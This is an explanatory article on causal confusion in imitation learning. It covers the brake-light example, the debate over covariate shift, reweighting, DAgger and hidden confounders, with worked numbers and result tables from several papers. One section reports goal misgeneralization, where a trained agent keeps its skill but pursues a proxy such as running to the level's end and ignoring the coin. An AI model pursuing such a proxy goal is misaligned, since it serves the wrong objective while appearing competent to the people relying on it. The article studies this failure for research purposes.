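# Remedies for causal confusion in imitation and offline learning

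## What is causal confusion, and why do good test scores hide it?

Imitation learning teaches a machine to act from an expert's behavior, recorded or live, without giving it a reward to maximize. The expert may be a person driving a car, an operator controlling a robot arm remotely, or a program that already plays a game well. Training produces a *policy*, the rule that maps what the machine observes to the action it takes. A policy has *causal confusion* when it responds to things that merely accompany the expert's actions instead of the things that cause them. Such a policy fails when the two no longer occur together. Some papers call this problem causal misidentification.

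The plainest method is *behavior cloning*, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The demonstrations become a long list of pairs, each with an observation x and the action a that the expert took on seeing it. Training then adjusts the policy π to make the average loss over all N pairs as small as possible:

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π(xᵢ), aᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's, for example as the squared difference between two steering angles. The formula doesn't include why the expert acted, so a feature that predicts the action lowers the loss whether or not the expert paid attention to it. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of the expert's gaze to guide policies, points out that nothing in training forces the policy to rely on causes.

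Engineers usually judge a supervised model by its *held-out error* (also called validation error), which they measure by comparing the model's predictions with the expert's actions in demonstrations kept out of training. They can also judge a policy by running it in its environment. In such a run, called a *rollout*, the policy's own actions affect what it sees next. Cowling (2026) notes in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* that each rollout on a real robot takes minutes of attention and a reset by hand. A quickly computed score that could stand in for rollouts would therefore save most of the work in a study.

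But held-out demonstrations contain the situations the expert reached, while a rollout contains those the policy reaches. A change in the mix of inputs is called a *covariate shift* if the right response to each input stays the same.

### Seeing and setting

Saying exactly what a confused policy gets wrong takes a little causal vocabulary. A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. Each node with arrows coming in also has a *structural equation*, which states how its value depends on the variables at the other end of those arrows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

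- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected, the knob at 3 (high), the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Now suppose someone sets the flame to 1 another way, such as with kerosene and a match. This is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable by hand so that its usual causes no longer influence it. To model it, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and remove the arrows into Flame from the graph. The intervention affects only what is downstream of the flame, so the meat comes out rare but the gas knob stays at 3.

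An intervention that sets X to x is written do(X = x). P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone set X to x in every case. The two can be very different. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) illustrates this with a barometer. Rain is likely when the barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather, so P(rain | do(barometer = low)) is just the ordinary chance of rain. The two probabilities differ because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. A common cause like this, which makes two variables correlate, is called a *confounder*. It is a hidden confounder if the learner does not observe it.

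Behavior cloning estimates P(a | x), which is how often the expert took action a in recorded moments that looked like x. A policy acting on its own needs P(a | do(x)), which is how often the expert would take action a if placed in situation x, regardless of what led to it.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), the paper that named the problem, illustrates it with a thought experiment that has become standard. Two neural networks with the same architecture are trained to imitate the same human driver. Network A's input shows the windshield and the dashboard, while network B's input is the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has an indicator that lights up the moment the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake only when the light is on, treating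 an effect of braking as its cause. De Haan and colleagues go on to look for the same symptom in real systems, a policy that drives worse when given more information.

How does the light come to predict the driver's next action, if the driver never looks at it? Think of the observation at time t as a set of separate features. Some of them influence the expert's action, such as a pedestrian in the road. The others are *nuisance features*, which correlate with the action and have no influence on it. Both kinds have a history. Say that a pedestrian steps out at time t − 1 and the driver brakes. At time t the light is on, because the driver braked a moment ago. The pedestrian is still in the road, because pedestrians do not vanish between two frames, and so the driver brakes again. The previous state and the previous action together are the confounder. They influence the light directly, and they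 influence the next action by way of the pedestrian. (The first version of the paper called the light itself a confounder, and the final version corrects this.)

A hypothetical example shows how little of the damage from causal confusion appears in a test score. Suppose the driver brakes in 10 percent of frames, and a braking frame is followed by another 95 percent of the time. Suppose also that the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. A policy that only copies the light is then wrong only in the first frame of each braking episode and the first frame after it, which together make up 1 percent of frames. The policy therefore scores 99 percent on held-out drives by the same driver. No amount of extra data from this driver would expose the problem, because the correlation is just as strong there.

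P(brake | light on) is 0.95 and P(brake | light off) is about 0.006. But P(brake | do(light on)) and P(brake | do(light off)) are both 0.10, the driver's overall braking rate, because switching the light by hand gives the driver no information about the road.

When the policy drives, the light comes on only if the policy has just braked, and the policy brakes only if the light is on. It starts with the light off, so it never brakes. During the demonstrations, a person watched the road and decided when to brake, and the correlation between light and braking depended on that person. The moments when braking has to begin mattered most, but they made up only half a percent of the data, so they had little effect on the test score.

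De Haan and colleagues formalize this by modeling any shift in the states that the policy encounters as an intervention on the state. A policy that gets P(a | do(x)) right is therefore robust to such shifts. They also prove a converse: under mild assumptions, a learner that agrees with the expert on P(a | do(x)) for every x and a must have the same arrows from features to action as the expert. Intervening on the features removes every arrow into them, so shared history no longer links the nuisance features to the action. Any feature that still correlates with the action must then have an arrow to it. The main assumption is *faithfulness*, which means that the variables have no independence beyond what the graph implies. In the car example, the equivalent experiment would be to switch the brake light on and off by hand and watch what the driver does.

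### Adding the previous action on purpose

To test whether trained networks make this mistake, de Haan and colleagues added a nuisance feature to each of five standard control tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to get up a steep hill, and Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. The other three tasks were the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward.

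Each task had two versions. In the "confounded" version, the policy's input also included the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, where the observation is a short list of numbers, the action was an extra entry in the list, and the learner was not given its position. In the Atari games, the action was a small white digit in a corner of the screen. The "original" version replaced the extra entry with random noise in MountainCar and Hopper and left out the digit in the Atari games. Both versions used the same network architecture and demonstrations, so they differed only in the extra input.

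In the first version of the paper, de Haan and colleagues plot reward for 100 to 5,000 training samples in MountainCar, 100 to 300,000 in Hopper and 10,000 to 800,000 in Pong, with five runs for each setting. All policies reached a held-out error close to zero. With the original observations, reward climbed toward the expert's level as the data grew. When the observations also included the previous action, the policies either needed many more demonstrations to reach that level or never reached it. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action played worse despite having a lower held-out loss.

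In Pong, the expert's last action carries information about its next one, so a policy that uses the last action predicts held-out demonstrations better. Anyone who picked the model with the best validation score would therefore have picked the one that played worse.

The design isolates the cause well, but the nuisance feature is very crude, since few real observations have the previous action written on them. The experiment establishes that the failure can happen in ordinary networks on ordinary tasks, but it gives little evidence of how often it happens when no such feature has been added.

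### A car that sees where it has been

For that question, the authors used a driving experiment that another group had run for a different purpose. *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a policy drives better if it gets a bird's-eye sketch of nearby cars and pedestrians along with the camera image. The group collected 2.5 million frames in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using the game's own navigation system as the expert. Every 30 seconds they disturbed the expert's steering with random noise so that the data would contain some recoveries from error, and then deleted the noisy frames.

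One of their variations drew the car's own recent positions into the sketch. They tried it with the sketch facing the direction of travel and with north always at the top. Each policy then drove in eight places new to it, two on highways and six at city intersections, for ten rollouts of about ten minutes of game time each. If the car got stuck for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, which counted as an intervention in the everyday sense.

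| Sketch | Own past positions | Held-out perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

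The table's "perplexity" is a negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so it can fall below 1, and lower is better. Including the history improved this score, but when the model drove, it roughly halved the distance between interventions and about doubled the collisions. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the first two rows as strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings.

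"Strong" may be a slight overstatement. The spread between rollouts is wide, although the same pattern in both orientations makes chance a less likely explanation. Nobody checked which feature the history-reading policy relied on, and Wang and colleagues gave a simpler explanation, that behavior cloning tends to overfit to the situations in the expert's data. The table does show that the held-out score ranked the policies in the wrong order, with an input that any engineer might have thought to add. A separate literature studies how policies come to copy their own past actions, which it calls the copycat problem.

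### When the policy stays competent

Causal confusion is closely related to *goal misgeneralization*, a problem studied in AI safety. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system remains capable in a new setting but pursues a proxy that matched the intended goal during training and no longer does. In the best-known case, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), an agent learned a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

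As with the brake light, two features occur together in training, and the learner picks up the wrong one. Early work on causal confusion mostly looked at policies that fail at the task, but Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, point out that the same mistake can also leave an agent pursuing the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the behavior stays coherent, which excludes systems that get stuck or act at random. So causal confusion can cause goal misgeneralization, but it can also produce an incompetent policy.

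### Held-out error in 2026

The 2019 experiments used small networks that chose one action at a time. The robot policies of 2026 are larger, often start from pretrained models and predict whole sequences of actions, but held-out error can be misleading for them too. Cowling trained four current kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of one task, in which a low-cost arm picks up a green ball and drops it in a basket, and compared their error on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 rollouts on the real arm. Cowling trained one of the four, Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random start, on both the full recordings and a trimmed copy, giving five sets of models. At 200 demonstrations, the models with lower held-out error tended to do worse on the robot (a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success). Diffusion Policy trained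 on the full recordings had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

In 96 percent of that policy's rollouts, the arm never left its rest position. Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the human operator always moved eventually. The closest they come is the short idle period before the operator starts, when a policy that never moves is correct to hold still. When Cowling cut the idle period from the training data, success in matched models rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, while held-out error got slightly worse. As with the brake light, the policy probably learned to use the arm being at rest as a cue to keep it there, because an arm at rest in the recordings mostly stays at rest.

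Some of this has more ordinary causes. The held-out error covered 24 future steps for Diffusion Policy and up to 100 for the others, and errors grow with distance into the future, so the shorter forecast tends to have a lower error. Comparing SmolVLA and π0.5, two pretrained models that take camera images and a verbal instruction, avoids this problem because both were scored over 50 steps. At 200 demonstrations their errors were nearly equal, 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38 and 73 percent, and almost the whole gap came from rollouts in which SmolVLA did not start. Lighting also played a part. The room was dimmer than during the recordings, and in brighter light the Diffusion Policy models without trimming started in 16 rollouts of 50 instead of 2. All of these results come from one task on one arm. Held-out error still predicted success well among the rollouts in which SmolVLA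 did move (a rank correlation of −0.81).

Such failures are frequent enough that Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call them "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They add that this holds whether one calls the problem causal confusion or covariate shift, since some researchers deny that it is causal.

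## Is it a causal problem or a change in the inputs the policy meets?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) make the best-known case against treating this as a causal problem. They accept that policies come to rely on brake lights and previous actions, but attribute the failures to covariate shift driven by feedback, in which one mistake can change the feature that the next decision depends on.

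If the problem is causal, fixing it requires finding out which features the expert responds to. If it is covariate shift, collecting more demonstrations or reweighting the existing ones may be enough.

### Nothing is hidden in the 2019 benchmarks

De Haan and colleagues called the previous state and action a confounder of the current state and the next action. Spencer and colleagues reply that two variables are confounded only if observing one and setting it by intervention lead to different predictions about the other. Here, that means P(a | s) differs from P(a | do(s)), where s is everything the learner observes. The two are equal in the 2019 benchmarks because the expert picks its action from the current state, the learner sees that state in full, and the past affects the action only through features the learner already has.

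This is consistent with the brake-light example, where seeing the light on and switching it on by hand gave very different chances of braking, because those chances were conditioned on the light alone. A policy that also sees the road can compare frames where the road is the same but the light differs. If the driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in the way, then P(brake | pedestrian, light off) and P(brake | do(pedestrian, light off)) are both 1.

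Behavior cloning is therefore *consistent* in these benchmarks, meaning that with unlimited data it arrives at the expert's policy. This holds if every combination of features appears in the data and the learner's *policy class*, the set of policies its network can represent, includes the expert's. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the 2019 failures came from too little data or too limited a policy class (misspecification).

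### How small errors compound

The damage that feedback can do has a well-known upper limit, which Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, introduced. Take a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total cost. If a policy π disagrees with the expert π* in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

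The argument follows the policy up to its first mistake. Until then it visits the same states as the expert would have, so its error rate on demonstrations still applies. Let ε_t be that error rate at step t. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. Now assume the worst, that the policy is lost from then on and pays the full cost in each of the T − t + 1 steps that remain. The extra cost is then at most

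Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ ε_t = T²ε

because the ε_t average to ε over the T steps.

Suppose a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. It loses an average of 4.9 steps over a 100-step task and 18.8 over a 200-step task, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, it would lose an average of 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

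Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state explicitly in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the ε in this bound is measured on the expert's states. Spencer and colleagues restate the bound with ε measured on the learner's states, a value that held-out demonstrations can't provide.

T²ε is also a worst case. Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which a policy with error ε loses about that much, but Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that cloning would solve that example perfectly after one demonstration. More generally, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that if the expert is deterministic, uses the same rule at every step and lies inside the policy class, cloning with the usual logarithmic loss needs a number of demonstrations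 that grows with T rather than T².

### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the policy class includes the expert and whether the expert visits the states the learner will reach.

In the easy regime, the policy class includes the expert. More data drives ε, and therefore T²ε, toward zero, so the advice is to collect more demonstrations and use a large enough network.

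In what they call the Goldilocks regime, the class leaves the expert out, so some error remains however much data there is. But the expert visits every state that the learner visits, at least occasionally. The *density ratio* of a state is how often the learner visits it divided by how often the expert does, and here it never exceeds some number C. A policy with error ε in the expert's states then has an error of at most Cε in its own. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Over T steps, cloning then costs at most min(TCuε, T²ε) more than the expert. If mistakes are easy to repair, u is small and the first term grows only in proportion to T. (*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) leaves open whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure of difficulty when the learner can't match the expert.)

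In the hard regime, the expert is also outside the learner's policy class, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. The density ratio is infinite in those states, so only the T²ε bound applies. Dataset aggregation (DAgger) asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. This lowers the bound to uTε, which is no improvement if a single mistake can ruin the whole run. Coverage also matters when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves lower bounds on how badly errors compound in that setting, and shows that expert data with sufficient coverage avoids the problem.

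### Reweighting stored demonstrations

The policy that copies the brake light falls in the Goldilocks regime. It never brakes in the earlier example. If pedestrians appear equally often whoever is driving, the frames divide as follows.

| Road | Light | Share of the driver's frames | Share of the copying policy's frames | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | On | 9.5% | 0% | 0 |
| Pedestrian | Off | 0.5% | 10% | 20 |
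| Clear | On | 0.5% | 0% | 0 |
| Clear | Off | 89.5% | 90% | about 1 |

The copying policy is wrong in the two middle rows, which make up 1 percent of the driver's frames. Suppose the only alternative is a policy that sees the road through a poor camera and gets 3 percent of every kind of frame wrong. Plain cloning selects the policy that relies on the light, because its error is 1 percent rather than 3. If we multiply each frame's loss by its density ratio, the copying policy's error becomes 10 percent, which is its true error when it drives. The other policy's error is still 3 percent, so the weighted loss selects that policy instead.

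This is the idea behind ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), the family of methods that Spencer and colleagues propose. It needs a simulator but no new answers from the expert:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator to see which states it reaches.
2. Estimate the density ratio for each stored demonstration frame.
3. Weight each frame's loss by that ratio and add the result to the losses from earlier rounds.
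4. Retrain on the total and repeat.

Keeping the earlier losses matters because once a policy brakes for pedestrians, the light follows its braking again. The newest weights alone would then favor a policy that relies on the light.

With this weighting, the extra cost is at most Tu(ε + γ), where γ measures the error in the estimated ratios. The bound no longer contains C, but ε is now the reweighted error, which can be much larger than the unweighted error. Large ratios also make the estimate depend on very little data. In 10,000 frames of the driver's data, only about 50 show a pedestrian with the light off, and each has a weight of 20. Spencer and colleagues suggest shrinking extreme weights in practice. They also analyze a version that compares the states following the learner's actions with those following the expert's. They report no experiments with ALICE because plain cloning did so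 well on the standard benchmarks that there was little left to improve.

### Do the cloning scores refute the 2019 result?

Spencer and colleagues trained clones on 25 expert runs of each of seven control tasks. The clones scored −107.8 in MountainCar, compared with the expert's −99.6, and 3258 in Hopper, compared with the expert's 3554. They also repeated experiments from earlier papers that had reported weak cloning results, including de Haan and colleagues', and report that cloning performed reasonably well with stronger optimization and different networks.

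But the clones that produced these scores did not receive the previous action as input. This setup corresponds to the "original" version of the 2019 tasks, where cloning also did well. Spencer and colleagues report the relevant test in an appendix, where they added the previous action to the input.

| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone that also sees the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
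| Hopper | 3554 ± 216 | 3258 ± 396 | not reported |
| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 | 2919 ± 1968 |
| Walker2d | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 | 4451 ± 1491 |

The MountainCar result supports Spencer and colleagues. The extra input did no harm, and since each run lasts about 100 steps, the clones had about 2,500 samples, well within the range that de Haan and colleagues tried. Better training may therefore explain that part of the 2019 result. The result on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, suggests the opposite. The average score fell by 17 percent and the spread more than doubled, although with so much variation the drop could be due to chance. The comparison did not include Hopper or any Atari game, so the question remains open for four of the five 2019 tasks.

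### When the shortcut sometimes fails in the data

Whether the dispute matters in practice depends on how the nuisance feature and the real cause are related in the demonstrations. The brake light fails to match the pedestrian's presence each time braking starts or stops. More data helps here because a flexible policy has to use the view of the road to fit those frames. Reweighting helps if the policy can't fit all the data. New queries also help, and are more efficient than further demonstrations, because a pedestrian appears with the light off in 10 percent of the copying policy's own frames but only 0.5 percent of the driver's. Spencer and colleagues are right that none of these remedies requires a causal graph. De Haan and colleagues are right about the symptom, since the extra feature still does harm at realistic amounts of data and held-out error still doesn't reveal it.

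Sometimes, though, the causal diagnosis leads to a much easier fix. Guo and colleagues train a small module to correct a large robot model whose weights stay fixed. When a human operator takes over, the module's target is the operator's action minus the action the large model intended. Guo and colleagues prove that if the module also receives the intended action as input, its task becomes equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, because it can cancel that action exactly, and no amount of data removes this shortcut. The harm fits Spencer and colleagues' account, since a big enough module with enough corrections would clone the operator well, while a small module with a handful of corrections can't. Guo and colleagues leave the intended action out of the input, because the operator was reacting to the scene and not to that action.

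### When the shortcut never fails in the data

Suppose the dashboard has a warning lamp that comes on whenever a sensor detects a pedestrian, and the sensor worked perfectly throughout the recordings. A policy that relies on the lamp and one that relies on the view of the road both match the recorded action in every frame. More recordings of the same kind won't distinguish the two policies, and neither will a larger network. Reweighting also fails, because the recordings contain no frame with a pedestrian and an unlit lamp to upweight.

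The T²ε bound still holds here. With ε at zero, the lamp-watching policy drives as well as the expert for as long as the lamp works. When the lamp burns out, the environment changes, and all three regimes assume a fixed environment. Asking the expert what to do about a pedestrian when the lamp is off would settle the matter, but someone has to pose that question deliberately, since running the policy with a working lamp never produces that state. De Haan and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument here, because the missing information is what the expert would do under an intervention. Spencer and colleagues can fairly call this a lack of coverage, but the missing frame still has to be collected.

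### When the learner cannot see the cause

Spencer and colleagues concede that a truly hidden confounder makes cloning fail even with unlimited data. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, construct a one-step example in which a robot can take a sheltered route, which succeeds three times in four, or an exposed route, which succeeds only when there is no wind. The wind blows in a quarter of the demonstrations, so the routes are equally good on average. The expert takes whichever route the robot is facing, which is the sheltered one two times in three. The learner can't see which way the robot faces and has only a compass, which is right in calm air and reversed in wind. Nobody observes the wind.

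Following the compass gives the best prediction of the expert's choice, and in the training conditions it succeeds in 68.8 percent of runs, compared with 75 percent for the expert. When the wind blows three quarters of the time, following the compass tends to put the robot on the exposed route when that route fails. Its success rate drops to 39.6 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for the expert. A policy that ignores the compass and takes the sheltered route two times in three succeeds as often as the expert in both conditions.

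Every compass reading occurs in the data and the task has only one step, so neither poor coverage nor compounding error explains the failure. More data would only make the estimate of the misleading correlation more precise. Tagor and colleagues prove that reweighting can't help either, because following the compass is the best prediction for each reading separately and so stays the best however the readings are weighted. New queries would record the expert's choices in the new wind, but the expert would still give different answers in situations that look identical to the learner. Theories of hidden confounders address what a learner can do about this. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers causes that only the expert sees, like the robot's heading, and causes that the expert can't see either, like the wind.

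But choosing the right features doesn't stop errors from compounding. Tagor and colleagues also cloned an expert that steers a simulated four-legged robot through mazes, using only features that are safe according to their causal analysis. The clone reached 88.9 percent of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, where a successful run takes about 300 steps, but only 71.2 percent in a large one, where it takes about 700. In the large maze, the clone followed the expert's path at first, then drifted into places the demonstrations didn't cover and couldn't find its way back.

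## Does asking the expert to label the learner's own states break the shortcut?

The expert could easily have told the lost robot in the large maze where to go, but nobody asked. Dataset aggregation (DAgger), which Ross and colleagues introduced in their paper on no-regret learning, collects those answers:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and save each observation with the expert's action.
2. Train a policy on all the data so far.
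3. Run that policy in the environment.
4. Ask the expert for the right action in every state the policy reached. Each such question is an expert query.
5. Add the answers to the data, keep everything from earlier rounds, and go back to step 2.
6. After N rounds, keep the policy that agrees best with the expert in states from its own runs.

In step 3 the policy acts on its own choices, even when they are wrong, and the expert's answers serve only as training labels. Early policies can waste many labels on situations that better policies never reach, so an optional variant gives the expert control at each step with probability β, which shrinks from round to round.

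DAgger requires more of the expert than cloning does. *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) points out that the expert must be able to give an action in any state, so someone who can only record demonstrations cannot fill that role.

### Why the extra cost grows with T instead of T²

The guarantee shows that DAgger finds a policy that makes few mistakes in the states the policy itself reaches, and it bounds the cost of such a policy.

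For the first part, imagine that the learner acts for the first t steps of a task and the expert finishes it. With t = 0 the cost is the expert's, J(π*), and with t = T it is the learner's, J(π). Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step. The change is then at most u, the largest cost of a single mistake. If ε_t is the learner's error rate at step t in its own runs, and ε is the average of these rates, adding up all T steps gives

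J(π) ≤ J(π*) + u Σ ε_t = J(π*) + uTε

Here ε includes errors in the states that follow a mistake, unlike in the cloning bound. With u = 2 and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the learner loses at most 0.2 steps over a 100-step task and 0.4 over a 200-step task. The clone that never recovered lost 4.9 and 18.8 steps on the same tasks.

The second part is harder, because retraining the policy also changes the states it will reach. Ross and colleagues handle this with *online learning*, the theory of repeated choices in which the learner commits to a choice before finding out how it will score. In round i, the learner commits to a policy π̂ᵢ. Its score is then ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ), its rate of disagreement with the expert in the states that π̂ᵢ itself reaches. The learner's *regret*, γ_N, is how much worse its average score over N rounds is than that of the best single policy in hindsight:

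(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) = ε_N + γ_N

Here ε_N is the error of that best single policy on the states from all N rounds. The left side averages each policy's error on the states it reaches, and at least one policy must do as well as the average. So if regret shrinks to zero, some policy in the sequence has an error close to ε_N on the states it reaches.

Retraining on all the data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best in every earlier round. Online learning theory calls this strategy Follow-the-Leader. Its regret shrinks roughly as 1/N if the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward like a bowl. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the contribution from regret is therefore a constant:

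J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

This version assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds required by the proof grows with u²T², although 20 rounds were enough in the original experiments. A deep network's loss is also not convex in its weights, so for modern policies the theorem is a guide rather than a strict guarantee.

The bound is useful only if u and ε_N are both small. A small u means the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes with little added loss, as a driver can steer back after drifting toward the edge of a lane. A small ε_N means some policy in the learner's class can match the expert's labels in all the states collected. That can be harder than matching the demonstrations, because the learner's states are more varied.

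### What the new labels do to the brake-light rule

The expert's labels can remove a shortcut, even though the proof doesn't involve causes. In 1,000 frames from the driver in the earlier example, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in 10 and the policy with the poor camera is wrong in 30, so cloning picks the rule based on the light.

When the light-copying policy drives in a simulator, the light stays off throughout, and a pedestrian is ahead in about 50 of every 500 frames. The expert labels those 50 frames "brake". Adding only them to the data makes the light rule wrong in 60 of 1,050 frames, or 5.7 percent. DAgger also adds the other 450 frames, which lowers the error rate to 60 of 1,500, or 4 percent. Either way, the light rule now has a higher error rate than the policy that uses the poor camera's view of the road, so retraining selects the camera policy.

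In the next round the new policy brakes for pedestrians, so the light comes on at roughly the right times again. But the shortcut doesn't regain its advantage, because the light now shows the learner's previous action, not the expert's. If the learner misjudges 3 percent of frames at random, a rule that follows the light repeats those mistakes one frame late. It also misses the moments when braking should start or stop, which brings its total error to about 3.9 percent.

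For the same reason, sharing control with the expert weakens the correction. A braking episode in this example lasts 20 frames on average. If the light-copying policy drives alone, all 20 contradict its rule. If the expert takes control at half of the steps, it soon brakes, the light comes on, and the policy then keeps braking by itself, so only about two frames per episode contradict the rule. On a real road, nobody can let a car drive at pedestrians to collect labels, which is one reason for methods that let the expert step in early.

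One of the original DAgger experiments has a similar structure. A program reads handwritten words one letter at a time, and its input can include the previous letter. A version that ignored the previous letter got 82 percent of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6 percent, although at test time the program had only its own guess of that letter. DAgger trained it with its own guesses as input and reached 85.5 percent.

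The gains were larger when the learner's actions affected everything it saw. In a kart-racing game, more laps from a human driver did not reduce how often a cloned controller fell off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The clone's input included Mario's last six actions, so it could also have been repeating those actions, but Ross and colleagues did not test for that.

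### Equal numbers of labels

DAgger adds data and also changes where the data comes from, so a fair test has to hold the number of labels fixed. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, using a simulated robot arm that pushes objects aside until it can grasp a target. The expert was a trained network that saw every object's position, while the learner lost sight of objects whenever the arm blocked the camera. They gave each policy the same number of training updates and averaged its success rate on 511 new scenes over three training runs.

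| States the expert labeled | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's own | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| The learner's | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| The expert's own | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Both, after three rounds of DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Having the expert label the learner's states (DAgger) instead of its own raised success by 21 percentage points with the same number of labels, while four times as many labels on the expert's states raised it by only 12. Most of the gain came in the first round of DAgger, which brought success to 87.1 percent. The next two rounds added about 2 points each, with confidence intervals that just included zero. DAgger mainly reduced failures in which the arm reached its step limit, from 18.0 to 2.1 percent of runs.

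The comparison matches the labels in the final training set, but DAgger must first train a clone on expert data to have a learner whose states can be labeled. Labeling also took almost no effort here because the expert was a program. The learner's input included its previous action, but Boyalakuntla and colleagues did not check whether the clone was copying it. The result is strong evidence that coverage of the learner's states matters, but it doesn't establish that a causal shortcut was the problem. The benchmarks built by de Haan and colleagues give a more direct test because they contain a known shortcut.

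### Labels the learner cannot match

DAgger did not improve accuracy in *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*, in which Chandok and Park (2026) trained models to annotate scientific images by clicking, as a simulated human annotator does. On two of nine tasks, tracking several animals and tracking an animal's limbs, behavioral cloning had 0 percent accuracy. They then ran the model on 50 examples of each task, letting a program that knew the right answers take control 10 percent of the time, and fine-tuned the model on the labels from those runs. Accuracy stayed at 0 percent, and in all 60 test runs the model reached the 500-step limit without placing a marker.

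Chandok and Park conclude that the model fails because the tasks are too hard for it, not because its errors compound. Their other results support this for limb tracking. Even when the model saw only states from the annotator's own sessions, just 37.1 percent of its markers landed within five pixels of the target. Its error was already high before it could drift, so ε_N is large and the bound guarantees little. The evidence is weaker for the other task, since Gemini 3 Flash completed 53.1 percent of 32 examples, although it also received a written description of the current state. Fifty examples is also a small test, and a model that rarely places a marker probably gives the expert few chances to label the later stages of the task.

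A learner can also fail to match the labels because the expert has information the learner lacks. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained policies to assign patients to four physicians as calls come in, with penalties for turning patients away. One expert knew every future call, another planned for a single possible future, and a third planned for several sampled futures at once. Cloning and DAgger each used 4,000 simulated sessions.

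| Expert | Cost with cloning | Cost with DAgger | Training hours, cloning / DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all future calls | 2137.4 | 1957.0 | 0.5 / 13.5 |
| Plans for one future | 1961.9 | 1943.3 | 1 / 18.3 |
| Plans for 5 futures | 1758.3 | 1748.2 | 3.8 / 17.0 |
| Plans for 30 futures | 1678.5 | 1674.2 | 23.7 / 45.2 |

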